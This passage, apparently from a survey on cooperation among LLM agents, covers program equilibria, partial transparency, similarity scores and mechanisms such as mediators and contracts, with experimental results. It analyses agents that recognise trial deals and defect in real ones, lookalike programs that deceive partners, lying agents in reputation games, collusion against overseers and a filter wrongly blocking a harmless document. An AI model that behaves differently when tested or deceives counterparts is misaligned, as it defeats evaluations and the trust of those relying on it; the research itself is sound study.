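Selfish came last because only Generous shared with it. Generous came second to last because three of the conditional strategies took from it as well. Mirror's win means little, since it finished only 0.05 ahead of the coalition, and if the model had read a single pair of documents differently, the dictator's score would have changed by 0.68 and the recipient's by 3.43. Selfish and Generous, the two unconditional strategies, would have stayed at the bottom after any one such change.

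The coalition and Chivalry took from each other, although both share with cooperators and punish defectors. They disagree about Generous: the coalition takes from it because its gifts help defectors survive, while Chivalry takes from anyone who would take from Generous. Two companies with sensible, readable policies could end up in the same position if they disagreed about how to treat a third.

Glass also simulated what happens when the more successful strategies become more common. Under strong selection, Selfish nearly disappeared from all 2,000 random starting mixes. About 80 per cent of the mixes ended with equal shares of Mirror, the coalition and the conditional cooperator, with no Generous left. In the rest, Chivalry and Generous both survived.

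These results depend on the exchange rate. Conditional sharers still took over at rates clearly above 1, including the data swap's rate of 2. At a rate of exactly 1, which applies when a player values every unit equally, sharing creates no joint gain. A large company dividing a small sum is roughly in this position.

### Misreadings and circular rules

DupocBot, the program that cooperates only if it can prove that its opponent will, defects against any program too complicated for it to analyse. A language model always gives a judgement, and rewording a document rarely changes that judgement. But it can be wrong in either direction, whereas DupocBot's failures only make it defect. The exchange rate also makes one error more harmful than the other. A strategy loses 0.68 when it wrongly shares, but 3.43 when a reader wrongly takes it for selfish, so its author has good reason to write clearly.

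Glass had two other models repeat all 81 decisions to see how much the verdicts depended on which model made them. GPT-5.6 Sol agreed with Claude Opus 4.6 on 79 and Claude Fable 5 on 78. All five disagreements were over borderline cases, such as whether Anti-exploiter helps defectors enough for the coalition to punish it. In eight of Fable's rounds, a cybersecurity filter blocked the harmless Chivalry document, and an older Claude model answered instead. An agent with such a filter could lose a good partner without either agent knowing why.

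The agreement is impressive, but the nine documents total only about 500 words, none was written to fool the model reading it, and the tournament's rules banned secret signals between strategies. A document written to exploit that model would be a much harder test.

Some rules have no single correct reading. When two copies of Mirror meet, each should share if the other would, so they follow the rule whether both share or both take. Nothing in Mirror's text determines which they should do. DupocBot avoids this circularity through Löb's theorem, and Oesterheld's simulating program avoids it by sometimes cooperating without looking at its opponent.

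In the tournament, Claude read the two documents and chose sharing, reasoning that reciprocal strategies such as tit for tat cooperate when they meet. Glass defends this choice as what the author of such a rule most likely intended, which seems right. But a model less inclined to assume cooperation could have read both documents correctly and chosen mutual taking, so the outcome depends on how a third-party model tends to interpret the documents as well as on what they say.

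According to Glass, Universalizability avoids the circle because it depends only on how copies of the recipient would treat each other. That doesn't help against Mirror, because how its copies would treat each other is the circular question. Chivalry does avoid the circle, because it depends on how the recipient would treat someone who always shares, which has only one answer. Mirror's author could also add an instruction to share whenever both answers fit.

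In the tournament, each document is the agent's actual strategy, because the model carries out whatever the document contains. A company deploying an agent elsewhere could publish Mirror's text and run Selfish, so others would have to take its description on trust until something, such as attestation, shows that the running agent uses the published text.

### When the opponent can look the same and act differently

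Duclaux and colleagues prove a theorem about this problem. In their model of partial transparency, a program receives a belief about its opponent instead of reading the opponent's code. The belief is a list of the programs the opponent might have submitted, with a probability for each. A rule called a transparency map, written τ, determines which belief each program gives its opponent. Under full transparency, the belief assigns probability 1 to the true program, and with no transparency, every program gives its opponent the same belief.

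Duclaux and colleagues use a threshold to turn such a belief into a decision. The program adds up the probabilities of all the opponents it would cooperate with if it were certain it faced them, and cooperates if the total is at least α, its level of caution. Suppose a version of DupocBot is given a belief of 50 per cent for a copy of itself, 30 per cent for an unconditional cooperator and 20 per cent for an unconditional defector. It would cooperate with the copy and the cooperator, so the total is 0.8. It cooperates if α is 0.8 and defects if α is 0.9. If the opponent turns out to be the defector, the version with α at 0.8 gets 0 in the data swap, so it has lost DupocBot's protection against exploitation.

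The theorem concerns players who can change what their program does without changing what the other side sees. Player i has *undetectable deviations* if, for every program π it might submit, every belief μ it might receive and every move x, there is a program ρ such that

τ(ρ) = τ(π) and run(ρ, μ) = x.

That is, some other program looks the same as π to the opponent but plays x. If both players have undetectable deviations, the outcomes of pure program equilibria (those in which nobody picks a program at random) are exactly the pure Nash equilibria of the original game.

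Suppose two programs cooperate in the data swap and each firm gets 2. The first firm can replace its program with a lookalike that defects. The second firm's program receives the same belief as before, so it still cooperates. The first firm now gets 3, so the original pair was not an equilibrium. The same argument rules out every outcome except mutual defection.

In the data swap, cooperation is impossible if even one player can deviate undetected. That player always gains by switching to an agent that looks the same but defects, so it must be defecting in any equilibrium. The other player must then defect too, because cooperating with a defector yields 0 and defecting unconditionally yields at least 1. A firm therefore gains nothing by making its own agent perfectly transparent if its partner's agent stays opaque.

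Most real signals fall between the extremes, and a cheat can hide some of the time. Suppose both agents see the same signal and cooperate only if it is good. Let h be the chance of a good signal when both agents are honest, and m the chance when a firm has replaced its agent with one that always defects. An honest pair earns 2h + (1 − h) = 1 + h each. The defector earns 3m + (1 − m) = 1 + 2m. Cheating doesn't pay as long as

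h ≥ 2m,

so a good signal must be at least twice as likely from an honest pair as from a pair with a cheat in it. The factor of 2 comes from the data swap's payoffs, and other games would need a different one.

### An agent that recognises the test

Testing agents before anyone deals with them could provide such a signal. Suppose a marketplace puts every agent through 20 trial deals and tells buyers whether it cooperated in all of them. An honest agent always passes, so h is 1. A dishonest agent cooperates when it recognises a trial and defects otherwise. If it never mistakes a real deal for a trial, it defects in every real deal. If it also recognises each trial independently with probability r, it passes with probability r²⁰.

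At r = 0.9, the cheat passes 12 per cent of the time and earns 1.24 on average, less than the 2 it would get by being honest. At r = 0.99, it passes 82 per cent of the time and earns 2.64. Cheating earns more than honesty once r exceeds about 0.966. With 100 trials, that threshold rises to 0.993.

More trials help only if the agent sometimes fails to recognise one. If every trial has a telltale feature, such as a delivery address that doesn't exist, r is 1 and the cheat passes any number of them. Its cheating then exactly meets the definition of an undetectable deviation. Duclaux and colleagues also conclude, in a footnote, that tests deter cheating only if the agent cannot tell them from the real thing. This cheat would fail the first trial it mistook for a real deal, so a marketplace would do better to spend its money on a few trials that are real purchases than on thousands of artificial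 ones.

### How much transparency cooperation needs

Duclaux and colleagues also measured how cooperation changes with transparency, using the same eight programs and payoffs as in their study of fully visible code. They defined transparency as the fraction of the uncertainty about the opponent's identity that a signal removes, and varied it from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01. They used two kinds of signal, one that tends to make programs that behave alike hard to tell apart and one that tends to do the same for programs whose code looks alike.

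At each level they listed all the equilibria and ran replicator dynamics from random starting populations. Cooperation increased abruptly. With the behavioural signal and a caution level of 0.8, every equilibrium was mutual defection at a transparency of 0.47. At 0.48 a fully cooperative equilibrium appeared, and every simulated population reached it.

More cautious programs needed more information to cooperate. At a caution level of 0.5, full cooperation became possible at a transparency of 0.14 with the behavioural signal and 0.07 with the code signal. At a caution level of 1, where a program must be certain before it cooperates, full cooperation was possible only with full transparency. Below the threshold, populations ended in mutual defection, except in three narrow ranges where they cycled without settling.

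The sharp threshold depends partly on an assumption about proof lengths. Whether that assumption is true is an unsolved question, and the answer affects the outcomes of some match-ups, as it did for fully visible code. Under the opposite assumption, high transparency still led to full cooperation, but no single threshold separated cooperation from defection.

The low thresholds are encouraging because they suggest that agents can cooperate while keeping most of their workings private. But the eight programs were fixed in advance, and nobody had designed one to look like a cooperator and defect. If a firm could add, for each cooperative program, a defecting program that produced the same signal, the theorem's argument would apply and the fully cooperative equilibria would disappear. In an open market, someone would have good reason to write such programs. The researchers were more interested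 in preventing cooperation than in promoting it, because their main concern is agents that collude against the people overseeing them.

### Why similarity might matter

A similarity score gives even less information, since it is a single number for how alike two agents are. In a 2023 theory by Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, each player submits a program that receives only a number for how different the two submitted programs are. Suppose each program in the data swap cooperates if the difference is below some cutoff. Two copies of the same program have a difference of zero, so they cooperate. If one firm instead submits a program that defects, the difference rises above the cutoff, the other program defects too, and the firm gets 1 instead of 2.

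This works for ordinary self-interested players because changing the program changes the number, but both sides must be able to trust that number. Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) point out in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* that the 2023 theory assumes such a number is available, and they try to build one for LLM agents.

Their own theory works differently. The score, b, is now fixed before the agents choose. Each agent treats it as the probability that the other will make the same change of plan as itself. A strategy s that both players use is an equilibrium if, for every alternative s′,

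u(s, s) ≥ u(s′, b·s′ + (1 − b)·s),

where the second entry means that the other player switches to s′ with probability b and otherwise stays with s. At b = 0 this is a Nash equilibrium. At b = 1, where the agents always choose alike, it picks out the best outcome that two players using the same strategy can reach.

In the data swap, an agent that defects from mutual cooperation expects b·1 + (1 − b)·3 = 3 − 2b, which is less than the 2 it gets by cooperating if b is above 1/2. An agent that switches from mutual defection to cooperation expects 2b, which is more than the 1 it gets by defecting if b is above 1/2. Mutual cooperation is therefore the only equilibrium when b is above 1/2, and mutual defection is the only one when b is below 1/2. But when agents read each other's code, mutual defection is always an equilibrium.

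The theory relies on the disputed argument that an agent facing a near-copy should choose as if its counterpart will match it. This argument follows from evidential decision theory but not from causal decision theory, under which an agent considers only the effects of its choice and so should defect even against an exact copy. Kundu and colleagues don't try to settle the dispute, and they accept that their equilibrium makes sense only to agents that reason evidentially to some degree.

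Principals may not reason that way even if their agents do. If a firm can replace its agent with a defector without changing the published score, it gets 3 by doing so, and no theory of how similar agents should reason prevents the replacement.

### How models respond to a score

Kundu and colleagues tested nine models with the data swap's payoffs. They told each model to maximise its own points and that the other agent's decision-making was X per cent similar to its own, with X ranging from 0 to 100 in steps of 10. Each model answered ten times at each level. When the prompt did not mention similarity, every model except GPT-4o nearly always defected, as in *CoopEval*.

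Six models (Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5) always defected at a score of 0 per cent, reached full cooperation somewhere between 60 and 80 per cent, and always cooperated at 100 per cent. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every score, while GPT-4o sometimes cooperated and sometimes defected throughout. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70 per cent of the time at a score of 80 per cent, but its cooperation fell back to zero at higher scores.

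The models' written reasoning explains some of this. At 100 per cent, both GPT-5.4 mini and Claude Haiku argued that defection is the better move, that the other agent would see this too, and that both would therefore defect. At 80 per cent, Haiku sometimes calculated that cooperating was worth 1.6 and defecting 1.4. Those figures are correct only if the other agent does the opposite in the remaining 20 per cent of cases. Cooperating is then worth more only when the score is above 75 per cent, rather than 50, so models may have switched at different scores partly because they made different assumptions about the remaining cases.

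Several models evidently calculated rather than just reacting to a friendly word. When the researchers raised the payoff for mutual cooperation to 5 and then to 10, the theoretical threshold for cooperating fell from 50 per cent to 20 and then 10. Gemini, DeepSeek and Gemma then cooperated almost always once the score reached 10 to 30 per cent. With more reasoning, Gemini also switched to cooperation more sharply, and at the original payoff it did so at the theoretical threshold of 50 per cent.

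But small changes in the set-up could undo the effect. When the prompt gave the equivalent percentage difference between the agents instead of a similarity score, Gemma cooperated only at a difference of zero, and Haiku stopped cooperating altogether. In a three-player public goods game, only Gemini cooperated at high rates, although the theoretical threshold there is still 50 per cent. Gemini, Grok and Qwen also cooperated when the prompt mentioned only that somebody had computed a score but that it was not available.

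### Scores from dice, exams and the models' own judgement

The researchers then told five of the models where the score supposedly came from. The sources included moral dilemmas, questions on decision theory, a difficult academic exam, and a career questionnaire that asked, for example, how much one would like to drive a bus. Two more were controls, in which an outside process assigned each agent the results of dice rolls or coin tosses. The prompt explained each source and urged the models to think hard about how much it mattered.

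The source of the similarity scores made little difference. Gemini and Haiku cooperated at high scores even when the scores came from dice or coins. Only DeepSeek and Gemma identified these scores as noise, and even they cooperated about 25 and 67 per cent of the time, respectively, at a score of 100 per cent. Two identical sequences of a hundred die rolls would suggest that somebody had copied one from the other, but would reveal nothing about how either agent makes decisions.

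All these scores were invented. In a final experiment, Kundu and colleagues calculated real ones from 150 questions in each of four sets. The first version was the share of questions on which two models gave the same answer. For the second, each model read the other's answers and explanations and, without seeing its own answers, judged how similar they were to its own thinking. The models then played the Prisoner's Dilemma with these scores. The table shows average payoffs, where 1 means everyone defected and 2 means everyone cooperated.

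| Questions behind the score | Score from matching answers | Score from the models' own judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Moral dilemmas | 1.73 | 1.73 |
| Personality test | 1.71 | 1.63 |
| Decision theory | 1.43 | 1.55 |
| Academic exam | 1.02 | 1.62 |

The models' exam answers differed so much that the models defected nearly every time. When they judged similarity themselves, they rated one another as very similar on the same exam and cooperated in 62 per cent of their moves. These ratings depended more on which model was judging than on whose answers it was reading, so they contain little information about the other agent. Tewolde describes this as a tendency to overestimate similarity.

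The share of matching answers is a more objective measure, but the same score means something different for each set of questions. Two agents that answer at random agree on about half of the moral dilemmas, a quarter of the personality test and none of the exam. The score is also not the probability that two agents will make the same choice in a deal. The models mostly treated it as that probability, even though the prompts reported how often random answers would match.

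One of the five models in this experiment, GPT-5.4 mini, had defected at every score in the earlier tests. Yet except when the score measured matching answers on the exam, every pair of models scored at least 62 per cent, which is high enough for most of the other models to cooperate often. The highest average payoff in any version was 1.80, when the models saw only each other's explanations on the personality test. If all five models played equally often, they would get the same average with four always cooperating and GPT-5.4 mini always defecting. The cooperators would then earn 1.6 each and GPT-5.4 mini 2.6. In that case, the version that looks best for cooperation would also be the best for the defector, and selection would soon favour GPT-5.4 mini.

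### Telling informative signals from persuasive ones

Scores set by rolling dice fail the condition h ≥ 2m, because a cheat is as likely to get a high score as an honest agent. An unverified description fails for the same reason. Similarity on general questionnaires is hardly better, since it gave GPT-5.4 mini high scores. A company could also fine-tune an agent to cheat in real deals without changing its answers about moral dilemmas.

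Knowing a model's developer helps an agent predict how much the model will cooperate, but predictions based on earlier models go out of date. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models from seven developers in 38 games and found that the developer was the main predictor of how much a model cooperated. However, the cooperation rate of OpenAI's models fell from 50.3 to 1.5 per cent between generations.

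Similar internal representations may be more informative than similar answers. *Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction* (2026) reports that, among 276 pairs of models playing eight games, pairs with more similar internal representations cooperated significantly more, even after controlling for differences in ability. This is a correlation across pairs of existing models, and the study did not test whether the measure would expose an agent modified to cheat. Measuring this similarity also requires access to the internals of both models, which companies are reluctant to give.

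The most promising score that Kundu and colleagues list compares how two agents say they would play the Prisoner's Dilemma itself at each level of similarity. It would separate GPT-5.4 mini from the models that switch to cooperation, because it measures the relevant behaviour. The researchers used it only as a label for invented scores and left it out of the final experiment, so nobody knows yet how well it would work. An agent that recognised the questionnaire could still answer as a cooperator would and then defect in the actual deal.

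## Repetition, reputation, mediators and side payments compared

A marketplace that cannot inspect the agents it hosts can still pair the same ones repeatedly, publish their records, offer to act on their behalf, or let them make payments that depend on their actions. All four approaches change what an agent gets if it defects, without changing its goals or code.

### Repetition

Suppose that after every data swap there is a probability δ of another swap between the same two firms. Both agents follow a rule called grim trigger: cooperate until somebody defects, then defect in every later round. If both cooperate throughout, each expects

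2 + 2δ + 2δ² + … = 2/(1 − δ).

An agent that defects in the first round gets 3 in that round and 1 in each later round, for a total of 3 + δ/(1 − δ). Cooperating is at least as good if δ ≥ 1/2. At δ = 0.8, the firms expect five swaps, and cooperating is worth 10 to each firm, compared with 7 for defecting.

The threat is believable because defecting is the best reply to a partner that has switched to permanent defection. But the firms must not know which swap will be the last. If they know, both agents defect in that swap because nobody can punish them afterwards. That removes the reason to cooperate in the swap before, and so on back to the first.

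Grim trigger also needs enough partners who play it. At δ = 0.8, it earns 4 in total against an unconditional defector, while a defector earns 5 against another defector. If a share x of the population plays grim trigger and the rest always defect, grim trigger earns 10x + 4(1 − x) on average and a defector earns 7x + 5(1 − x). Grim trigger does better only if x is above 1/4. Repetition can therefore protect cooperation that already exists but may fail to start it. Under grim trigger, one accidentally corrupted file also ends cooperation permanently.

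LLM agents can have similar trouble forgiving. In *The Memory Curse*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) had copies of the same model play social dilemmas for up to 500 rounds and varied how many past rounds the agents could see. They tested seven open-weight models in four games, and cooperation declined as the visible history grew in 18 of the 28 model-game combinations. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 92 per cent of the time when shown two past rounds and 21 per cent when shown eighty. Five of the other six models almost always cooperated in that game when shown at least one past round.

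The length of the text does not seem to cause the drop in cooperation. When Liu and colleagues replaced 78 of the 80 visible rounds of the trust game with invented records of mutual cooperation, the models became much more cooperative again. An operator who wants agents on a platform to have long relationships might therefore do better to show them only their recent interactions.

### Reputation

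Many agents in an open market will never meet twice. A reputation system lets strangers see how an agent treated its earlier partners, so an agent that cheats one partner can lose the cooperation of the next.

In *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026) analyse a game in which agents take turns to help a stranger, each giving up c so that the stranger gains b. Each round counts γ times as much as the one before it. If all agents can see each other's past actions, cooperation can be an equilibrium when γ ≥ c/b. The data swap amounts to two such acts of help with c = 1 and b = 2, so the threshold is 1/2, the same as for repetition.

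It is less obvious what the record should contain. Suppose one agent cheats a partner, and a later partner punishes the cheat by defecting against it. The punisher's record now shows a defection, perhaps against an agent that cooperated in that round. A stranger who sees only this record cannot tell the punisher from a cheat, so punishing harms the punisher's reputation and agents may stop doing it.

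A fuller record, which also shows what the punisher's partners had done before, solves the problem in theory. Agents can then apply a rule called standing, under which an agent loses its good reputation only by defecting against another agent that still has one, so punishing a cheat does not damage the punisher's reputation.

### Mediators

A mediator is a third party that follows a publicly known plan to act for the players who delegate their decision to it. In the data swap, a suitable plan is to cooperate for both agents if both delegate, and to defect for an agent that delegates alone. The table shows the first firm's payoffs.

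| | Second agent delegates | Second agent cooperates | Second agent defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First agent delegates** | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| **First agent cooperates** | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| **First agent defects** | 1 | 3 | 1 |

Delegating is at least as good as either alternative in every column, so the agent doesn't have to predict what its partner will do, but it has to trust the mediator to follow the plan. Delegators can spread in a population of defectors from any starting share, because they earn 2 from each other and 1 against defectors, the same as defectors earn against each other.

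A badly designed plan loses these advantages. In the three-player public goods game, a mediator can contribute for the players only if all three delegate to it. Each player then gets 1.5, and a player who stays out gets 1. If the mediator instead kept contributing for the other two after one player left, that player would get 2, so every player would want to leave.

### Side payments

A side payment is an agreed transfer that depends on what the players do. Suppose the two firms agree that an agent that defects against a cooperator must pay the cooperator an amount t. Defecting against a cooperator then yields 3 − t, and cooperating with a defector yields t. If both agents make the same choice, neither pays.

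If the side payment t is above 1, cooperating is the better choice whatever the other agent does. With t = 1.5, an agent gets 2 by cooperating with a cooperator and 1.5 by defecting. Against a defector, it gets 1.5 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. A forfeited deposit has the same effect on the defector, but a side payment goes to the victim.

### What the theory guarantees

Tewolde and colleagues prove a theorem that covers all four mechanisms. Let s\* be a Nash equilibrium of the original game, and let a be a combination of actions that every player strictly prefers, so that

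uᵢ(a) > uᵢ(s\*) for every player i.

Under each mechanism, the players can then receive the payoffs of *a* in a subgame perfect equilibrium, meaning a set of strategies that remains a Nash equilibrium from every point the game could reach. Carrying out a threat is therefore never against a player's interest. For repetition and reputation, the theorem requires that another round be likely enough. For reputation, it also requires the fuller kind of record. If agents see only their partner's own games, the researchers prove a weaker result about ordinary Nash equilibrium, in which punishing need not be in the punisher's interest.

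The proof uses a version of grim trigger for every mechanism. With a mediator, for example, each player proposes the right plan, votes only for that plan, delegates if it wins and otherwise plays s\*. No player gains by departing from this, because doing so leads back to s\*, which is worse for everyone.

For the data swap, the theorem shows that mutual cooperation is possible, but mutual defection remains an equilibrium. A side payment above 1 would rule out mutual defection, but both firms must first sign the contract. An agent that expects its partner to reject every contract loses nothing by doing the same. The theorem gives no reason to expect LLM agents to find the better equilibrium, so Tewolde and colleagues tested whether they do.

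### Six models under each mechanism

The researchers used the same six models, four social dilemmas and self-interested instructions as in their baseline, which had no mechanism. The models made more than 50,000 decisions across all conditions.

For repetition and reputation, the prompt gave an 80 per cent chance of another round and showed the last three rounds. For mediators and side payments, the agents designed the rules themselves. Each agent proposed either a mediator or a contract, which is a list of payments attached to the possible actions. The agents then voted for every proposal they approved of, and the proposal with the most votes won. Each agent then decided whether to delegate to the winning mediator or, in the case of side payments, whether to sign the winning contract. The contract took effect only if everyone signed.

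The table gives average payoffs on the same scale as the baseline, from 0 (all defect) to 1 (all cooperate). The last column shows the average after selection by replicator dynamics.

| Mechanism | Prisoner's Dilemma | Public goods | Traveler's Dilemma | Trust game | Average | After selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contracts | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.801 | 0.999 |
| Mediation | 0.83 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.695 | 1.000 |
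| Repetition | 0.77 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.89 | 0.587 | 0.992 |
| Reputation, partner's own games | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.67 | 0.321 | n/a |
| Reputation, with earlier partners | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.43 | 0.227 | n/a |

Every mechanism beat the baseline of 0.072, but by very different amounts. Contracts scored higher than mediation overall because of the public goods game. In the other three games, contracts and mediation scored almost the same, at about 0.78 and 0.77. Repetition did better than both in the trust game.

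The order changes again in the stag hunt, a fifth game that the researchers ran as a check. Two players do best by hunting a stag together, but a player who hunts it alone gets nothing. Neither gains by letting the other down, so the only obstacle is doubt about what the other will do. Both forms of reputation brought average payoffs to at least 4.9 out of 5, while contracts reached only 4.3. Contracts did not help GPT-4o or the small Qwen model much, possibly because they were too complicated for those models. When doubt is the only obstacle, a simple record of past behavior may work better than a contract.

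### Why selection helped

Selection had left the population worse off, but it favoured cooperation once agents had a mechanism. A defector can no longer profit much from cooperators, so the models that fail to use the mechanism do worst.

GPT-4o, the clearest example, scored 0.243 under mediation, while the two versions of Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored above 0.85. It sometimes concluded that delegating was its best option but still chose at random to "stay unpredictable". Once such models became rare, nearly every interaction ended in cooperation.

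The result for repetition may be the most useful in practice, because repetition needs neither a mediator nor anyone to collect payments. But the simulation included only six general-purpose models, none built to exploit the others. Tewolde and colleagues leave agents with special training or extra software to future work. There is no figure for reputation because replicator dynamics needs a payoff for each pairing of models, and agents under reputation change partners every round.

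### Scores above 1 and a generous Claude

Under contracts, Gemini 3 Flash averaged 1.055 with reasoning and 1.138 without. Both scores exceed what a player gets when everyone cooperates, which is possible because payments can transfer value between players. If the data swap had a side payment of 2.5, a cooperator facing a defector would get 2.5, more than the 2 from mutual cooperation. An agent that signs a contract with a large penalty can therefore profit from a partner that defects despite the penalty.

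Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged only 0.557 under contracts because of the public goods game; it scored between 0.81 and 0.89 in the other three games. In the public goods game it earned 0.85 points on average, less than the 1 point it would have got if everyone had kept their money. The small Qwen model earned 1.78, more than the 1.5 it would have got if everyone had cooperated fully. Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes "overly nice" and note that this usually stopped mattering once selection had made the occasional defectors rarer.

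Claude's result in that game has a standard error of 0.62 points, so it probably depends on a few extreme contracts. The format accepted any whole number as a payment, so one bad agreement could outweigh many good ones. A principal might want to cap the payments its agent can promise, even if the agent usually negotiates well.

### How good the proposals were

The agents mostly designed sound mechanisms. In the Prisoner's Dilemma and the trust game, 80 to 89 per cent of the mediators they proposed made it an equilibrium for everyone to delegate and cooperate. The rate was about 22 per cent lower in the other two games. GPT-4o's proposals often failed in both of these, GPT-5.2's in one and Qwen's in the other.

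Contracts did even better in the public goods game, where 94 per cent of the proposals made cooperating at least as good as defecting whatever the others did, compared with 81 per cent in the Prisoner's Dilemma. The trust game was harder because the two players have different roles, and a contract has to give both a reason to cooperate. Claude's proposals succeeded 83 per cent of the time in that game, and the other models' between 50 and 67 per cent.

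Voting made up for much of the bad design. In most settings, at least one proposal won every agent's approval 70 to 90 per cent of the time, so a group needed only one member that could write a good proposal. Once a contract won the vote, all players usually signed it. GPT-4o and Qwen delegated less reliably to the winning mediator, which helps to explain why mediation fell behind contracts at first and caught up after selection.

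Proposed mediators and contracts are easy to inspect before they take effect. A mediator's plan for the data swap is two lines long, giving one action for when a single agent delegates and one for when both do. Tewolde suggests that mediators and contracts worked best because an agent can see how they change its payoffs, whereas under reputation it has to work out what a stranger's history implies.

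### Why reputation did badly

The agents punished bad records without rewarding good ones. They defected 80 to 100 per cent of the time against partners that had defected in the previous round. But they cooperated less with partners that had just cooperated than with partners that had no history, so a clean record brought little benefit. In the public goods game and the Traveler's Dilemma, all models except the two Geminis defected in 50 to 100 per cent of first rounds, which left few agents with a clean record.

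The fuller record did worse, although in theory it should help agents recognise justified punishment. Tewolde suspects that the extra information became clutter. Liu and colleagues' results fit this explanation but concern much longer histories with a single partner.

The difference is also not robust. Nearly two thirds of it comes from the trust game, and the order sometimes reversed when Tewolde and colleagues varied the settings in the Prisoner's Dilemma. With two rounds of history instead of three, agents earned 1.54 points with the fuller record and 1.49 with the shorter one. With a 90 per cent chance of another round, they earned 1.41 and 1.32. The safer conclusion is that these models gained nothing from the extra information.

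Reputation can work much better when it spreads through public messages. Zhu and colleagues let the recipient of each act of help or refusal post a message about it to the whole group, choosing one of five tones to show how it judged the act. No pair met twice, and the agents pursued their own long-term interests. The four reasoning models never cooperated without messages, but with messages they cooperated between 69 and 100 per cent of the time when the game had no fixed end. When the agents knew which round was last, the reasoning models mostly defected even with messages, as the theory predicts.

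When the researchers replaced the messages with a bare 1 or 0, cooperation dropped sharply unless the agents had been told which digit was good. Even then, several models did worse than with full messages. This supports another of Tewolde's suggestions, that the agents in the earlier experiment lacked a shared norm for interpreting one another's histories.

Gossip also lets agents lie about each other. Zhu and colleagues added two agents that always defected, praised each other and falsely accused the rest. Most models still earned more than the two liars, because they compared the messages with their own experience and stopped helping the liars. This is encouraging, but two crude liars are an easier test than a company that sells good reviews.

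All these agents also saw the same messages or records. *The Reciprocity Gradient* (2026) describes a 2018 analysis by Hilbe and colleagues, in which well-known reputation rules could become unstable once agents relied on private and noisy observations. If two agents disagree about whether a third deserved punishment, each may regard the other as a cheat. Platforms that keep separate records could easily produce such disagreements.

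### How far the ranking holds

Tewolde and colleagues again ran each match-up only three times, so the averages are more reliable than the individual scores, but the gap between contracts and mediation comes largely from one game. Tewolde also stresses that the experiment compared particular versions of each mechanism. Contracts might do worse without the vote, and judging by the gossip results, reputation could do far better.

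The experiment also gave every mechanism perfect conditions. The mediator always followed its plan, the payments always arrived, and the histories were always accurate. In a real data swap, payments would depend, like the deposit, on someone judging the files. The mechanisms that performed best, contracts and mediators, also depend most on such outside help.

To make these differences visible, Tewolde proposes "mechanism cards", modelled on the documents that AI companies publish about their models. A card would list what a mechanism requires, what it guarantees in theory, which version was tested and how it failed.

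### When the mechanism costs money

In these games, a payment only moves points between players. *Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents* (Fu, Xu and Ren, 2026) tested commitments in three simulated financial settings where a promise to pay can itself weaken the institution that makes it.

In the first setting, 15 depositors keep 15 units in a bank. A depositor gets 1 per unit by withdrawing early and 1.114 by staying until the end, if the bank survives. The bank has little cash and must sell long-term assets at a discount to pay those who leave, so too many withdrawals ruin it. In the second, eight lenders decide whether to renew their loans to a borrower whose assets mature later than its debts. The third is a crowdfunding campaign that needs pledges from 14 of 15 backers, who earn interest on their money while they wait. The bank and the loans resemble the stag hunt, because staying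 is best if everyone else stays.

The experiments used seven models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5, with five runs for each combination of model, setting and mechanism. All agents in a run used the same model. In the baseline, the agents could not communicate, and the bank failed in 77 per cent of runs and the borrower failed in 83 per cent.

Fu and colleagues then added three mechanisms. In the first, the bank, borrower or founder could offer to pay participants that promised to stay. In the second, it could ask for the same promise without payment. In the third, the participants could form their own coalition. The table shows how often each setting ended well.

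| Outcome | No mechanism | Paid promises | Unpaid promises | Coalition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank survives | 23% | 54% | 71% | 74% |
| Borrower repays all lenders | 17% | 51% | 63% | 57% |
| Project launches | 77% | 97% | 86% | 86% |

Paid promises came last among the mechanisms in two of the three settings. In the bank setting, this is because the promised payments add to the bank's debt, so fewer withdrawals can ruin it. If nobody withdraws, the bank will end with cash and assets worth about 18.17 and owe depositors 16.71. Nine withdrawals of 1 unit are enough to use up the difference of about 1.46. If five depositors promise to stay without payment, nine of the other ten must withdraw to ruin the bank. If the bank instead offers those five 0.1 each, its debt rises by 0.5 and seven withdrawals are enough.

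The banks, borrowers and founders therefore made few paid offers. Across the three settings, 30 per cent of participants committed within two rounds under paid promises, compared with 57 per cent under unpaid promises and 60 per cent in coalitions. Speed mattered because withdrawals cause more withdrawals. Of the 29 baseline runs in which the borrower failed, 26 ended before the borrower's first assets matured.

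Payments still helped Claude Sonnet 5 in the crowdfunding campaign. It launched in all five runs with payments, but in none of the five baseline runs, the five with unpaid promises or the five with coalitions. DeepSeek's depositors kept the bank from failing in every run, even without a mechanism, while GPT-5.6 Sol's depositors ruined it in at least four out of five runs whatever the mechanism. A regulator would therefore learn little from testing a mechanism on a single model.

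Fu and colleagues conclude that communication works better than compensation, but their experiment cannot fully separate the two. All three mechanisms gave agents more timely information than the baseline, and they differed in who moved first and how easily an agent could leave. They ran each combination five times, so even a mechanism that failed every time for one model could have a true success rate of up to about 43 per cent.

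The simulation also enforced each commitment by blocking withdrawals until it expired. Real depositors would have the strongest reason to break such a promise during a run, when the bank most needed them to keep it.

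## Contracts that agents negotiate themselves

The contracts in *CoopEval* attached payments to single moves. Commercial deals usually take longer. One side pays, ships goods or adapts its equipment first, and the other side must do its part later, when it may prefer to ask for better terms or do nothing.

### The hold-up problem

Suppose a supplier can spend $8,000 to adapt a water treatment unit to one aquarium's tanks. The work raises the unit's value to the aquarium from $10,000 to $22,000, and no one else has any use for the unit. If the two sides settle the price after the supplier has spent the money, the aquarium can offer $1,000. The supplier loses $7,000 by accepting and $8,000 by refusing, so it accepts. A supplier that foresees this does not adapt the unit, and the two sides miss out on a joint gain of $4,000. Economists call this the hold-up problem.

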